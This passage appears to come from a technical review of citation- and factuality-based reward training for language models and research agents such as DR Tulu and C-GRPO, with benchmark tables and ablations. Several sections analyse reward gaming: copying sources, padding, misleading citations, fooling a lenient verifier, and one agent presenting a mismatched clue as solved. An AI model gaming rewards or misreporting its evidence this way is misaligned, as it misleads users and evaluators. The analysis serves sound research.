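The competing method uses claim checks to label training data rather than to compute a reward. VeriScore marks each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, GPT-5 rewrites the answer to keep only what the reliable steps support, and the model learns to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer. Precision rose by 7.5 to 10.6 points on all five models. Recall fell by 1 to 6 points on the three Qwen models and rose on the two Llama models. GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and ran the test, so some of this advantage may reflect GPT-5's consistency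 with its own judgments.

In the table below, detail level is the number of supported claims where the source reports it and recall otherwise.

| Work | Base model | Reward | Precision | Detail level | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | VeriScore precision plus judge | 45.0 → 68.1 on six benchmarks, 12.2 points of it from RL | 23.5 → 29.0 supported claims | Original VeriScore, with different models from those in training |
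| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Binary RAR | 23.8 → 54.2 on biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 supported claims | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, checking for support |
| Li and colleagues (KLCF) | Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained | Checklist plus truthfulness model | 43.5 → 55.2 on LongWiki, 68.5 → 70.4 on LongFact | Recall 66.1 → 68.1 on LongWiki, 61.4 → 77.6 on LongFact | Qwen2.5-72B, largely against Wikipedia |
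| *Only Say What You Know*, rerun | Llama-3.1-8B | VeriScore precision plus detail and judge | 62.9 → 63.0 on five benchmarks | Recall 67.7 → 80.6 | VeriScore run by GPT-5 |
| *Only Say What You Know*, rerun | Qwen3-8B | Binary RAR | 60.2 → 62.7 on five benchmarks | Recall 79.4 → 76.2 | VeriScore run by GPT-5 |

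## What did citation rewards do for agents that search the web and write reports?

A deep-research agent keeps the text it retrieves from the web, so software can compare each claim in its long, cited report with the snippet the claim cites, without searching again. In the best-documented case, DR Tulu-8B, RL that included such a check raised citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 by 23 to 25 points over the supervised stage. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the citation reward, because it was only one part of the reward and was used for about a third of the training. A second method, C-GRPO, gives credit for cited evidence only when the agent's final answer is right. Agents trained with it answered more questions correctly and wrote better reports, but the report scores did not cover citations.

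### How DR Tulu learns to write reports

Most open search agents learn from questions with short answers. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, which is easy to compute but useless for open-ended requests such as literature reviews. Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu on open-ended requests. It starts from Qwen3-8B and has three tools: Google search, a browser that returns a page's text, and a search engine for paragraphs of scientific papers. Every snippet comes back with an ID, and the agent wraps a claim in its answer in a tag that contains the ID of the supporting snippet. Readers can then go straight to the passage, whereas commercial agents usually link only to a whole page.

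In the supervised stage, the model imitated about 16,000 worked examples, most of them written by GPT-5 with search tools. Shao and colleagues removed examples with a broken format and, for short questions, examples with wrong answers. These filters did not check whether the citations supported the claims. That makes the supervised stage a cleaner baseline than the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where VeriScore had picked the training answers. Shao and colleagues also tried a second round of supervised training on the model's own answers, keeping only those that scored above 0.6 on both citation precision and coverage of the required content. This improved the supervised model, but RL starting from it gave worse final results, so they dropped the second round.

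RL training used GRPO on about 9,000 long-form requests, with eight answers per request. The main reward came from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, in which negative weights marked faults. A judge model (GPT-4.1 mini) gave the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the score was the weighted sum of these marks divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, if a question has two positive criteria with weight 1 and one fault with weight −1, an answer that meets one criterion fully and the other halfway scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. If it also has the fault, it scores 0.5/2 = 0.25.

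Shao and colleagues call their training method reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. For most of the questions, a language model writes the first criteria by reading the top search results and listing what a good answer should contain. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the eight answers the agent has just written and adds criteria that separate the better ones from the worse ones. The method drops a new criterion once all eight answers get the same mark on it. Of the remaining new criteria, it keeps the five with the widest spread of marks.

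Searching makes the criteria more specific. Only 22% of the criteria that a model wrote without searching named a particular fact, compared with 56% of the search-based ones and 52% of those added during training. A model can meet a vague criterion such as "The response should discuss benchmarks" by inventing a benchmark, which is harder to do when the criterion is "The response should mention benchmarks A and B."

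A rubric of this kind checks only the facts it lists, so an error that no criterion covers does not lower the score. The judge receives only the question, the answer and one criterion. Without the sources, it cannot check whether a citation supports its claim. DR Tulu therefore used a separate citation reward.

### The citation reward

The training software extracts the claims from an answer, along with the snippet IDs that each claim cites. A judge model then gives each claim two marks, which Shao and colleagues call recall and precision. These differ from the benchmark scores of the same names.

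- Recall r is 1 if the cited snippets, joined together, fully support the claim, 0.5 if they support part of it, and 0 if they don't support it. A claim with no citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.
- Precision p is 1 if the joined snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim with no citation gets 1.

The claim's score f is the harmonic mean 2rp/(r + p), or zero if both marks are zero. The whole reward is

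citation reward = 0.6 × (average f over all claims) + 0.4 × (share of cited IDs that exist)

Here is an answer with three claims, in which every cited ID is real:

| Claim | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited snippet fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The cited snippet supports part of it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| No citation, but it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average f is 0.56, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 = 0.73.

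Because of the second term, an answer with misleading citations can score higher than one with no citations. If every claim cites a real snippet but none of the snippets supports its claim, the average f is zero, yet the answer still scores 0.4. An answer with no citations, half of whose claims are common knowledge, scores only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The flaw probably matters most early in training. Once all eight answers to a question cite only real IDs, each gets the same 0.4, so GRPO compares them only on how well their claims are supported.

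The precision mark is also lenient. It depends on whether the joined snippets are relevant, so an agent can usually add a useless citation next to a good one without losing points. ALCE's citation precision would score the useless citation zero. A partly supported claim gets 0.67 here, but ALCE's entailment check gives a partly supported sentence no credit.

The two remaining rewards took less compute. One increased with the number of searches, up to three. The other gave 0.5 for marking off a final answer, 0.3 for including at least one citation tag (whether or not the citation was correct), and 0.2 for making at least one valid search query.

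### Citation scores before and after RL

The November 2025 version of *DR Tulu* gives these citation scores on ScholarQA-CS2, under that benchmark's definitions.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After the supervised stage | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| After RL | 88.6 | 73.7 |

RL accounts for 22.1 of the 33.4 points gained in recall, or about two-thirds, roughly the same share as in precision. GPT-4.1 mini supplied the reward in training, and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the test.

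The model has changed since then. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists releases after 1,000, 1,900 and 4,000 training steps, the last from February 2026. The 2026 conference version of the paper has the same overall scores as that page and reports that RL raised citation precision by 25.2 points and recall by 20.0. If the supervised model's citation scores stayed the same, the final agent has a precision of about 90.5 and a recall of about 71.6, so it cites a little more accurately than the earlier release but leaves slightly more claims without full support.

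The newer version's overall scores are below. The last three benchmarks cover medicine, scholarly questions and general research reports, and their totals don't include a separate citation score.

| Model | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| DR Tulu, supervised stage | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
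| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps of RL | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 |
| DR Tulu, 4,000 steps of RL | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B, open) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 |

ScholarQA-CS2 combines four scores. RL raised DR Tulu's rubric coverage by 11.0 points, answer precision (which penalizes irrelevant text) by 7.8, citation precision by 25.2 and citation recall by 20.0. These gains average 16.0 points, which matches the rise in the overall score, so the two citation scores account for about 70% of DR Tulu's gain on this benchmark.

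Citation scores also account for much of DR Tulu's lead over other systems. Tongyi DeepResearch, which learned mainly from short-answer questions, doesn't write citations, so it scores zero on two of ScholarQA-CS2's four measures and can't get more than 50 overall. Its average on the other two works out to 93, so it covered the topics well and stayed relevant. DR Tulu leads it by an average of 15.6 points across the four benchmarks, and 10.5 of those points come from ScholarQA-CS2. On the other three, DR Tulu's lead is 5 to 9 points, which is still a good result for a model about a quarter of the size.

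The comparison with OpenAI's agent is closer. DR Tulu is 0.7 points ahead on average because of its 8.7-point lead on ScholarQA-CS2. It trails by 1.0 to 3.5 points on the other benchmarks, and two of OpenAI's scores come from samples of only 100 questions.

### How much did the citation reward cause?

Verifying citations required many calls to a judge model, which slowed training considerably. Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward off after 650 steps, when they found that it had stopped improving the agent. They turned it on again from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The final checkpoint was therefore trained for 1,300 steps with the reward and 2,700 without it, and the headline scores were measured right after the second period with the reward.

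Citations got worse after the reward was removed, which is evidence that the reward had an effect, but they stayed accurate for quite a while. The November figures appear to come from the step 1,900 release, because the HealthBench score was 50.2 in that version and 42.2 at step 1,000. If so, citation precision was still 88.6 after about 1,250 steps without the reward.

Shao and colleagues also split one training run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without. The branches performed comparably, and they conclude that the rubric reward, rather than the auxiliary ones, drives DR Tulu's gains. That is plausible for overall performance, but the experiment is weaker evidence about citations. Both branches share what the model learned before the split, so unless the split came at the very start, the comparison shows only the effect of keeping the reward on. Comparing overall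 performance can also hide a difference in citations, because they make up half of the score on one of the four benchmarks.

The order in which the scores improved suggests the opposite. By step 1,000, DR Tulu had made 84% of its total RL gain on ScholarQA-CS2, the only one of the four benchmarks that scores citations separately, but only 28% on HealthBench, 24% on ResearchQA and 17% on DeepResearch Bench. Most of the ScholarQA-CS2 gain came in the period that included the first 650 steps, while the other three scores improved mainly later, under the rubrics.

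In a rubric experiment that fits this pattern, Shao and colleagues trained three versions of an earlier supervised model for 500 steps each. The first used one general rubric for every question, with criteria such as thoroughness and coherence. The second used criteria written for each question without searching, and the third used search-based criteria. None used evolving rubrics.

| Training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
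|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier supervised model | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| + RL, one general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| + RL, criteria written without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| + RL, search-based criteria | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

With the general rubric, the score on ScholarQA-CS2 rose by 7.2 points, while scores on the other three benchmarks fell. The rubric is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise. The citation reward should have been active throughout these 500 steps, because Shao and colleagues switched it off only after 650 steps in their ablations. It probably produced most of the 7.2 points, perhaps together with the format reward. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the table gives only overall scores. All three runs also trained only on scientific questions, which resemble those in ScholarQA-CS2, so the agent may simply have become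 better at that kind of question.

If the inference is right, question-specific criteria added another 2 to 3 points on ScholarQA-CS2 at this stage. Training from the supervised model without ever using the citation reward, and reporting citation precision and recall, would show whether the inference is right.

The verifier doesn't seem to need to be strong. Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps using Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, to score citations and rubrics and to write new criteria. The score on ScholarQA-CS2 was 85.3, against 85.8 with the GPT models, and the average over the four benchmarks was 1.3 points lower. So an 8-billion-parameter model can supply a usable signal about whether citations support claims, and the agent's gain didn't depend on learning a better model's preferences.

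### Ways to score well with poor citations

Shao and colleagues note that an agent can maximize citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, which is the easiest way to write a supported claim. The citation reward gives a copied sentence full marks, but a report made of copied sentences does little of the work the user wanted. To discourage copying, Shao and colleagues let GPT-4.1 add "copies retrieved text" as a negative criterion when some of the eight answers copy and others don't, which lowers the rubric scores of the answers that copy.

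A small experiment tested this mechanism on a different fault. Qwen3-8B was trained without tools on a single request for a survey paper, starting with one criterion. Some answers were Python code, a known tendency of Qwen models. With evolving rubrics, criteria against irrelevant code were added, and the model produced such code less often as training continued. When the original criterion was kept fixed, irrelevant code was not penalized.

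Evolving rubrics can stop an exploit while it is spreading, but not after every answer has it. If all eight answers copy, they all get the same mark on the criterion against copying, and the software removes that criterion. GRPO relies on differences between the answers' scores, so the criterion couldn't have affected training anyway.

A second weakness of the formula is that it can reward padding, because the reward averages over claims and easy claims raise the average. If the three-claim answer that earned 0.73 gained seven correctly cited statements that were irrelevant to the question, the average f would rise from 0.56 to 0.87 and the reward to 0.92, even though the two badly supported claims hadn't changed. Only the rubric, which can include criteria about irrelevant text, discourages padding. DR Tulu probably didn't pad more after RL, because its answer precision on ScholarQA-CS2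 rose by 7.8 points during training.

One answer that Shao and colleagues publish shows a subtler gap. Asked how a variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease, DR Tulu concluded that the most likely mechanism is a harmful gain of function. It left this conclusion outside the citation tags and instead tagged the simpler statement that the ClinVar database lists the variant as pathogenic. The cited source supports that statement, but the conclusion, which answers the question, has no source of its own. Whether the reward penalizes this depends on whether the claim extractor treats the two statements as one claim or two.

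### Credit for evidence only when the answer is right

DR Tulu's citation reward does not depend on whether the report answers the question correctly. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) give credit for citations only when the answer is correct. They use long, puzzle-like questions with one short answer so that software can check the result.

One example question asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The clues start with an entity that raises money for three health organizations, including a hospital that later moved into a former religious college in a city known for its stone buildings. They then lead through the city's bus depot and a highway to the road. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO gave the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, after 21 rounds of searching, but it never identified the city. In its reasoning, it considered Ottawa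 and St. Paul, then decided that a citation for the road's transfer was enough. A reward based only on the final answer gives this the same score as a complete solution.

Zhang and colleagues add a check on the evidence. Before training, a language model splits each question into statements about unknown entities, such as "E4 educated a male activist E6". During training, a judge model (DeepSeek-V3.2) examines each finished answer in three steps:

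1. It looks for the name of every unknown entity in the agent's final response. A statement goes on to the next step only if the response names all the entities in it.
2. It decides whether the pages cited in the response fully support the statement with those names filled in.
3. A graph search keeps only the supported statements that connect to the final answer through shared entities.

The evidence score is the share of all statements that survive. The training method, C-GRPO (citation-aware GRPO), combines it with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

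reward = 0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × (evidence score ÷ highest evidence score in the group)

Suppose a question has ten statements. One agent answer is right and has eight surviving statements, a second is right and has four, and a third is wrong and has six. The highest evidence score is 0.8, so the rewards are 1.0, 0.85 and 0. Ordinary GRPO would give rewards of 1, 1 and 0.

The second step is a looser citation check than DR Tulu's. It pools the text from all the cited pages, up to 20 of them, and checks whether the combined text supports each statement. An agent that attaches the wrong page to a sentence is therefore not penalized if it cites the right page elsewhere in the response.

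### What C-GRPO improved

Zhang and colleagues trained 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Accuracy in the table is the average percentage of correct answers across four sets of difficult search questions: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA. Each agent had a context budget of either 64,000 tokens, as in training, or 128,000. E-GRPO, a rival method, gives partial credit to wrong answers if the agent found some of the intermediate entities. The last two columns show overall scores for research reports on DeepResearch Bench.

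| Training | 4B accuracy, 64k | 4B accuracy, 128k | 30B accuracy, 64k | 30B accuracy, 128k | 4B reports | 30B reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 | 33.81 | 37.51 |
| + GRPO | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 | 34.79 | 39.30 |
| + E-GRPO | 28.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 | 36.59 | 36.12 |
| + C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 | 37.51 | 41.99 |

C-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO in every comparison, by 2.6 to 8.0 points of accuracy and by about 2.7 points on reports at both sizes. The contrast was sharpest with the larger budget, where ordinary GRPO left the agents slightly less accurate than they were after the supervised stage, while C-GRPO improved them by 5 to 6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the agents' use of tools changed during training. The GRPO agent made fewer and fewer tool calls and came to rely on the last few clues, which wastes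 a larger budget. The C-GRPO agent's tool calls fell at first and then kept rising as it looked for evidence for more of the statements.

The agents had trained only on short-answer questions, so the better reports suggest that the training transferred to report writing. For the 30B model, the gain over GRPO was largest in insight (4.2 points) and comprehensiveness (3.7), and smallest in following instructions (0.9). DR Tulu scored 45.4 on the same benchmark, but the results aren't directly comparable because Shao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, while Zhang and colleagues used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

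These report scores cover comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, but not whether the citations support the claims, so the 2.7 points don't show a gain in faithfulness.

The only test of citation support used BrowseComp questions that all three 30B agents had answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues split those questions into statements, an average of 10.1 per question, and applied the reward's three steps.

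| 30B agent | Pages cited | Statements with all entities named | Supported by cited pages | Also connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| + GRPO | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| + C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Cited pages supported 65% of the statements after C-GRPO, compared with 61% after the supervised stage and 52% after ordinary GRPO. Much of C-GRPO's advantage over GRPO therefore comes from GRPO's decline from the supervised stage. C-GRPO added 0.4 supported statements per question to the supervised stage's result. The test used the same procedure as the reward, so it isn't an independent measurement of the agents' citations.

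Zhang and colleagues checked the judge by reviewing 10 answers by hand. They found that it was right about 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 statements. The answers came from the supervised 30B model, however, so the review can't show whether RL later taught the agent to exploit the judge's mistakes.

One of the C-GRPO agent's showcase answers has small faults that such a check might miss. The puzzle involves a spy who blew their cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent found a page saying that an old acquaintance recognized the spy in Shanghai. It noted in its reasoning that this didn't match the clue, but cited the page anyway and presented the clue as solved. The answer also lists Shanghai among places in the Americas. The agent still correctly concluded that the journalist in the puzzle was Australian, whereas the GRPO agent settled on an American novelist with hardly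 any evidence.

### Which part of the check matters?

Each ablation changes one part of C-GRPO and uses the 4B model with the larger budget. The figures are averages of the same four accuracy scores.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised stage | 30.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.7 |
| C-GRPO | 36.6 |
| C-GRPO without the entity step | 34.3 |
| C-GRPO without the connection step | 31.9 |
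| C-GRPO with evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Rewarding wrong answers for their evidence removed the whole benefit and left the agent worse than ordinary GRPO. Early in training, a group of eight answers often has few right ones, or many that scored zero for exceeding the length limit. A wrong answer with some supported statements then scores above the group's average, so GRPO makes it more likely. Without the connection step, the agent learned to find entities that fit individual statements but were unrelated to its final answer, much like a claim that is supported but off topic.

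The weight of the evidence credit also affected accuracy, which was 30.8 with a weight of 0.1, 36.6 with 0.3 and 32.4 with 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight distracts the agent from finding the right answer.

The table doesn't include a version of C-GRPO without the support step, which reads the cited pages. An agent rewarded only for naming every entity and connecting the statements might do nearly as well or much worse. The results therefore show the benefit of rewarding a complete chain of reasoning with sources, but how much of it comes from the citation check is unknown, as with DR Tulu.

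The condition that made C-GRPO work is also hard to apply to reports, because a request for a literature review has no single right answer to determine whether the evidence earns credit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their statements depend on the structure of synthetic questions. Open requests often don't state their requirements, which leaves nothing to split into statements.

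## Do the gains hold under another judge, other evidence or unfamiliar tasks?

A verifier can reject a claim that the evidence supports or accept one that it doesn't. Let p be the true precision of a model's answers, s the rate at which the verifier passes supported claims, and f the rate at which it passes unsupported ones. The verifier then reports

observed precision = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose 60% of a model's claims have support, and the verifier passes 95% of those and 15% of the others. Measured precision is then 0.57 + 0.06 = 0.63, close to the true 0.60. Now suppose training teaches the model to word unsupported claims in ways the verifier tends to accept, so that it passes 50% of them. Measured precision rises to 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77, although no more of the claims have support than before. A reader who assumed the old error rates would infer that true precision had risen to about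 0.78.

The verifier stays the same in this example, but f depends on which unsupported claims the model makes, so an error rate measured before training may not hold afterwards. Errors do less harm when their rates stay constant. With s and f fixed at 0.95 and 0.15, a real gain of 10 points in precision appears as a gain of 8.

A second verifier can reveal a false gain only if it rejects claims that the first wrongly accepted, which is less likely when both use the same search results. The developers of these methods often tested new tasks and sometimes used a new judge, but they seldom changed the evidence. Amatya and colleagues later changed it in their reproduction.

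### Eight citation judges

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, measured the errors eight language models made when scoring citations in research reports. They generated one long report on 25 topics and planted faults in about 60% of its cited claims. The 19 kinds of fault included wrong dates, reversed causes and links to real pages on the wrong topic. One edited sentence calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. A judge should mark that page as relevant but not as supporting the claim.

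Each judge made 1,248 decisions, one on relevance and one on support for each of the report's 624 pairs of a claim and a citation. Six language models voted on the correct labels, and a human reviewer checked every result and settled the 378 cases in which the models disagreed. The table gives each judge's F1 score for finding good citations, which combines precision (the share of citations the judge passed that were good) and recall (the share of good citations the judge passed). Costs are relative to the cheapest judge.

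| Judge | Cost | Relevance, F1 | Support, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

The more expensive judges did not perform better. The 95% confidence intervals for support overlap across all eight judges, so the table does not establish a ranking on that measure.

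Judges with similar F1 scores made different mistakes. When judging citation support, GPT-5.4-mini (F1 0.671) wrongly rejected 18% of the good citations and GPT-OSS-120B (F1 0.649) wrongly rejected 47%. Together with the F1 scores, these rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the bad citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%. If those rates held for an ordinary report in which 60% of the citations were good, GPT-5.4-mini would accept 55% of all its citations and GPT-OSS-120B would accept 33%.

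A lenient judge used as a reward gives credit for some bad citations, and training will teach the model to produce more of them. Leung and colleagues expect a strict judge to make rewards sparse, which could teach a model to hedge or to cite less. If a model learned to copy its sources' wording, a strict judge such as GPT-OSS-120B might also accept more of its good citations, which would raise s and the score even though the model cited no better.

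The judges erred mostly by being too strict. The correct labels mark 79.3% of the citations as relevant, but the judges passed only 43% to 72%. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits, such as partial truths and wrong attributions, and nearly all of the plain reversals. Leung and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about strictness than about missed fabrications. That conclusion fits a fixed set of faults better than it fits training. RL samples thousands of answers and reinforces those that pass, so the roughly 14% of subtle edits that the judges missed could matter more in training than that average suggests. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't train a model with any of the eight judges.

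Its data are also narrow, since all the pairs come from one deliberately faulty document and only about 115 of them have real support. The eight models don't include GPT-4.1 mini or DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored citations in training for DR Tulu and C-GRPO respectively.

On the 378 disputed cases, all eight judges did worse on relevance, but three did better on support. The models that had voted on the labels agreed with the human reviewer on 38% to 85% of the disputed relevance cases and 43% to 67% of the disputed support cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on support overall but fell to 0.672 on the disputed cases, while GPT-5.4-mini rose to 0.780. The prompt caused some of the trouble with relevance because it asked both whether a page was on the same topic and whether it supported the claim.

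A second judge doesn't help with errors that all judges make. In one example from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests models that grade whole research reports, a report on lifelong learning had no references but offered details such as a "60.82% power reduction". The Gemini judge's written reasoning included the possibility that the citations were fictional, but the judge still rewarded the report for being specific. The benchmark distinguishes weaknesses of one model family, which a mixed panel of judges could reduce, from a more common fault that persisted with every judge used, which is rewarding qualities that the grading criteria don't mention.

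### Citation training on expert questions

Huang and colleagues tested their LLaMA-2 models on 2,169 ExpertQA questions. They scored citations with AutoAIS, which measures the share of sentences that the citations support and is close to ALCE's citation recall. They scored the claims themselves with FActScore, which was not used in the reward. The last two columns below are calculated from the published totals.

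| Model | AutoAIS | FActScore | Sentences per answer | Supported sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 57.0 | 85.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, prompted | 19.6 | 82.8 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Imitation of ChatGPT | 51.3 | 83.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| + PPO, fine-grained | 56.2 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| + rejection sampling, fine-grained | 63.5 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| + both, fine-grained | 66.1 | 83.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

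The citation gain carried over to the new questions, where it was 14.8 points over the imitation model, more than the gain in citation recall on any of the three training datasets. Rejection sampling produced most of the gain by adding supported sentences. PPO then raised the score by another 2.6 points but shortened the answers by about half a sentence each, and roughly half of the lost text had been supported.

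All six models scored between 82.8 and 85.8 for factuality on FActScore, including the prompted LLaMA-2, which hardly cited anything. So the training changed how well the answers matched their citations but not the share of claims that were true.

Only the questions in this test were new. AutoAIS measures nearly the same thing as the training reward, and the passages came from the same web crawl as the ELI5 training passages.

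### New topics and new prompts for factuality training

*FactAlign* uses LongFact prompts from the same 38 topics for training and testing, so its main result provides little evidence about unfamiliar subjects. A further experiment used factual training data from only 19 topics and tested on both those and the other 19.

| Gemma 2B, F1@100 | Topics seen in training | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
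| Supervised stage | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| General preference data only | 69.5 | 68.2 |
| General data plus factual data from the 19 seen topics | 76.5 | 72.2 |

The factual data added 7.0 points on the familiar topics and 4.0 on the new ones, so a little over half of its benefit carried over.

The results on biographies were similar. FActScore rose by 2.8 points for Gemma, 2.9 for Phi-3 Mini and 7.9 for Llama 3. Gemma's biographies also grew from 27 claims to 52, so the number of unsupported claims in each rose from about 12 to about 21. Again, only Llama 3 made fewer unsupported claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo checked claims against Wikipedia in training and in both tests, so neither the judge nor the evidence changed.

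Chen and colleagues used more varied test sets. Their training questions imitated LongFact and WildChat, while FactBench-Hard draws on a different collection of chatbot conversations and Factory-Hard consists of difficult prompts that people had verified. Compared with the supervised stage, RL added 4.3 points of precision on LongFact, 8 to 12 on four other sets, and 28 on Factory-Hard. The smallest gain was on LongFact, which suggests that RL did more than teach the model to answer questions like those in training.

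The final evaluation used a different judge from training, but the two were related. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 checked the claims in the evaluation, and Llama 3.3 70B checked them in training. The model being trained was also a Llama, so all three may miss the same errors. The evaluation's claim extractor was based on Mistral, a different model family. The evidence came from Google results throughout.

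The GPT-4o comparisons are more independent of the reward, but they don't measure whether answers are true. Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison on two existing reasoning models. GPT-4o preferred QwQ-32B to Qwen 2.5 32B 68% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3 55% of the time, although both reasoning models were at least 10 points less precise than the models they were compared with. A good win rate is therefore poor evidence about errors, though it can rule out an irrelevant or useless answer.

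### DR Tulu on unfamiliar work

Shao and colleagues scored ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ResearchQA with GPT-4.1 mini, the judge used in training. In the November 2025 version, RL added 14.5 points on ScholarQA-CS2, 4.4 on DeepResearch Bench and 5.8 on ResearchQA, so the gains weren't limited to the benchmark scored by the training judge.

RL training used only requests for long answers, but Shao and colleagues also tested an early version of the agent, after 1,000 training steps, on short factual questions. GPT-4.1 only had to decide whether each answer matched a reference, so the scores depended much less on the judge's discretion.

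| Percentage correct | SimpleQA | 2Wiki | WebWalker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 70.5 | 44.0 | 27.9 | 47.5 |
| DR Tulu, supervised stage | 75.5 | 66.5 | 31.9 | 58.0 |
| DR Tulu, after RL | 80.1 | 68.0 | 39.1 | 62.4 |

RL added 4.4 points on average. Padding or a confident tone can't make a wrong name correct, so the agent probably became better at finding information. However, the supervised stage had included short questions, so the format wasn't new to the model, and these scores don't cover citations.

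For a harder case, the team built GeneticDiseasesQA, 47 questions about 24 gene variants that cause disease. The questions ask for information that specialists use to decide whether a patient might be eligible for a gene therapy, and the reference facts come from work by medical geneticists. GPT-4.1 scored each report on four things:

- whether it gave the facts that the experts had recorded
- whether the cited statements contained the kind of evidence requested, such as tests on a patient's own cells
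- whether at least one statement related several sources to each other
- what share of the cited claims had full support in their sources

DR Tulu beat Qwen3-8B with the same search tools by a wide margin on all four and scored higher overall than Gemini 3 Pro with search. It trailed the best commercial systems on the experts' facts, but its citations supported its claims about as well as theirs did.

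These results are encouraging for an agent with no training in the field, but they can't show what RL contributed because the comparison leaves out the supervised version of DR Tulu. The judge was also not very different from the models used in training, where GPT-4.1 wrote the evolving criteria and a smaller version of it scored the answers. With 47 questions, each question is worth about 2 points, so small gaps between systems mean little.

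The citation-support score also relies on different evidence for different systems. For DR Tulu, Qwen3-8B and the research agent Ai2 ScholarQA, GPT-4.1 checked claims against the cited snippets. The OpenAI and Gemini systems give only web addresses, so the team downloaded the full pages and used those. A full page may contain support that a snippet lacks, but a judge can miss a sentence in a long page and a download can fail, so it is hard to say which systems this favors. The same mismatch affects the comparison with OpenAI's agent on ScholarQA-CS2, but not DR Tulu's gain over its own supervised stage, since both versions cite snippets.

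The second problem is that the score counts only cited claims. An agent can avoid lowering its score by leaving its boldest conclusion uncited, as DR Tulu did in the answer about the CACNA1A gene.

### When the training reward and the benchmark disagree

Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training didn't necessarily mean better benchmark scores, and their paper has an appendix on the mismatch. One possible cause is a biased judge, because reward gained from a rising f won't carry over to a test with a different judge. Another is that the training questions, which the team describes as often unlike those in the benchmarks, could let an agent really improve on them without improving on the benchmarks. Comparing rewards with benchmark scores isn't enough to distinguish the two causes.

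A citation score can also change for reasons unrelated to the sources. When the team trained on all its supervised examples instead of a subset, the ScholarQA-CS2 score dropped slightly, mostly because of the citation measures. The team suspects that some examples contained stray tags naming a language model, which the agent learned to reproduce and the citation scorer penalized. RL later restored the citation scores. If the team is right, part of the 23-point gain in citation precision came from cleaner formatting, though probably a small part, since the original drop was slight.

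### What people checked

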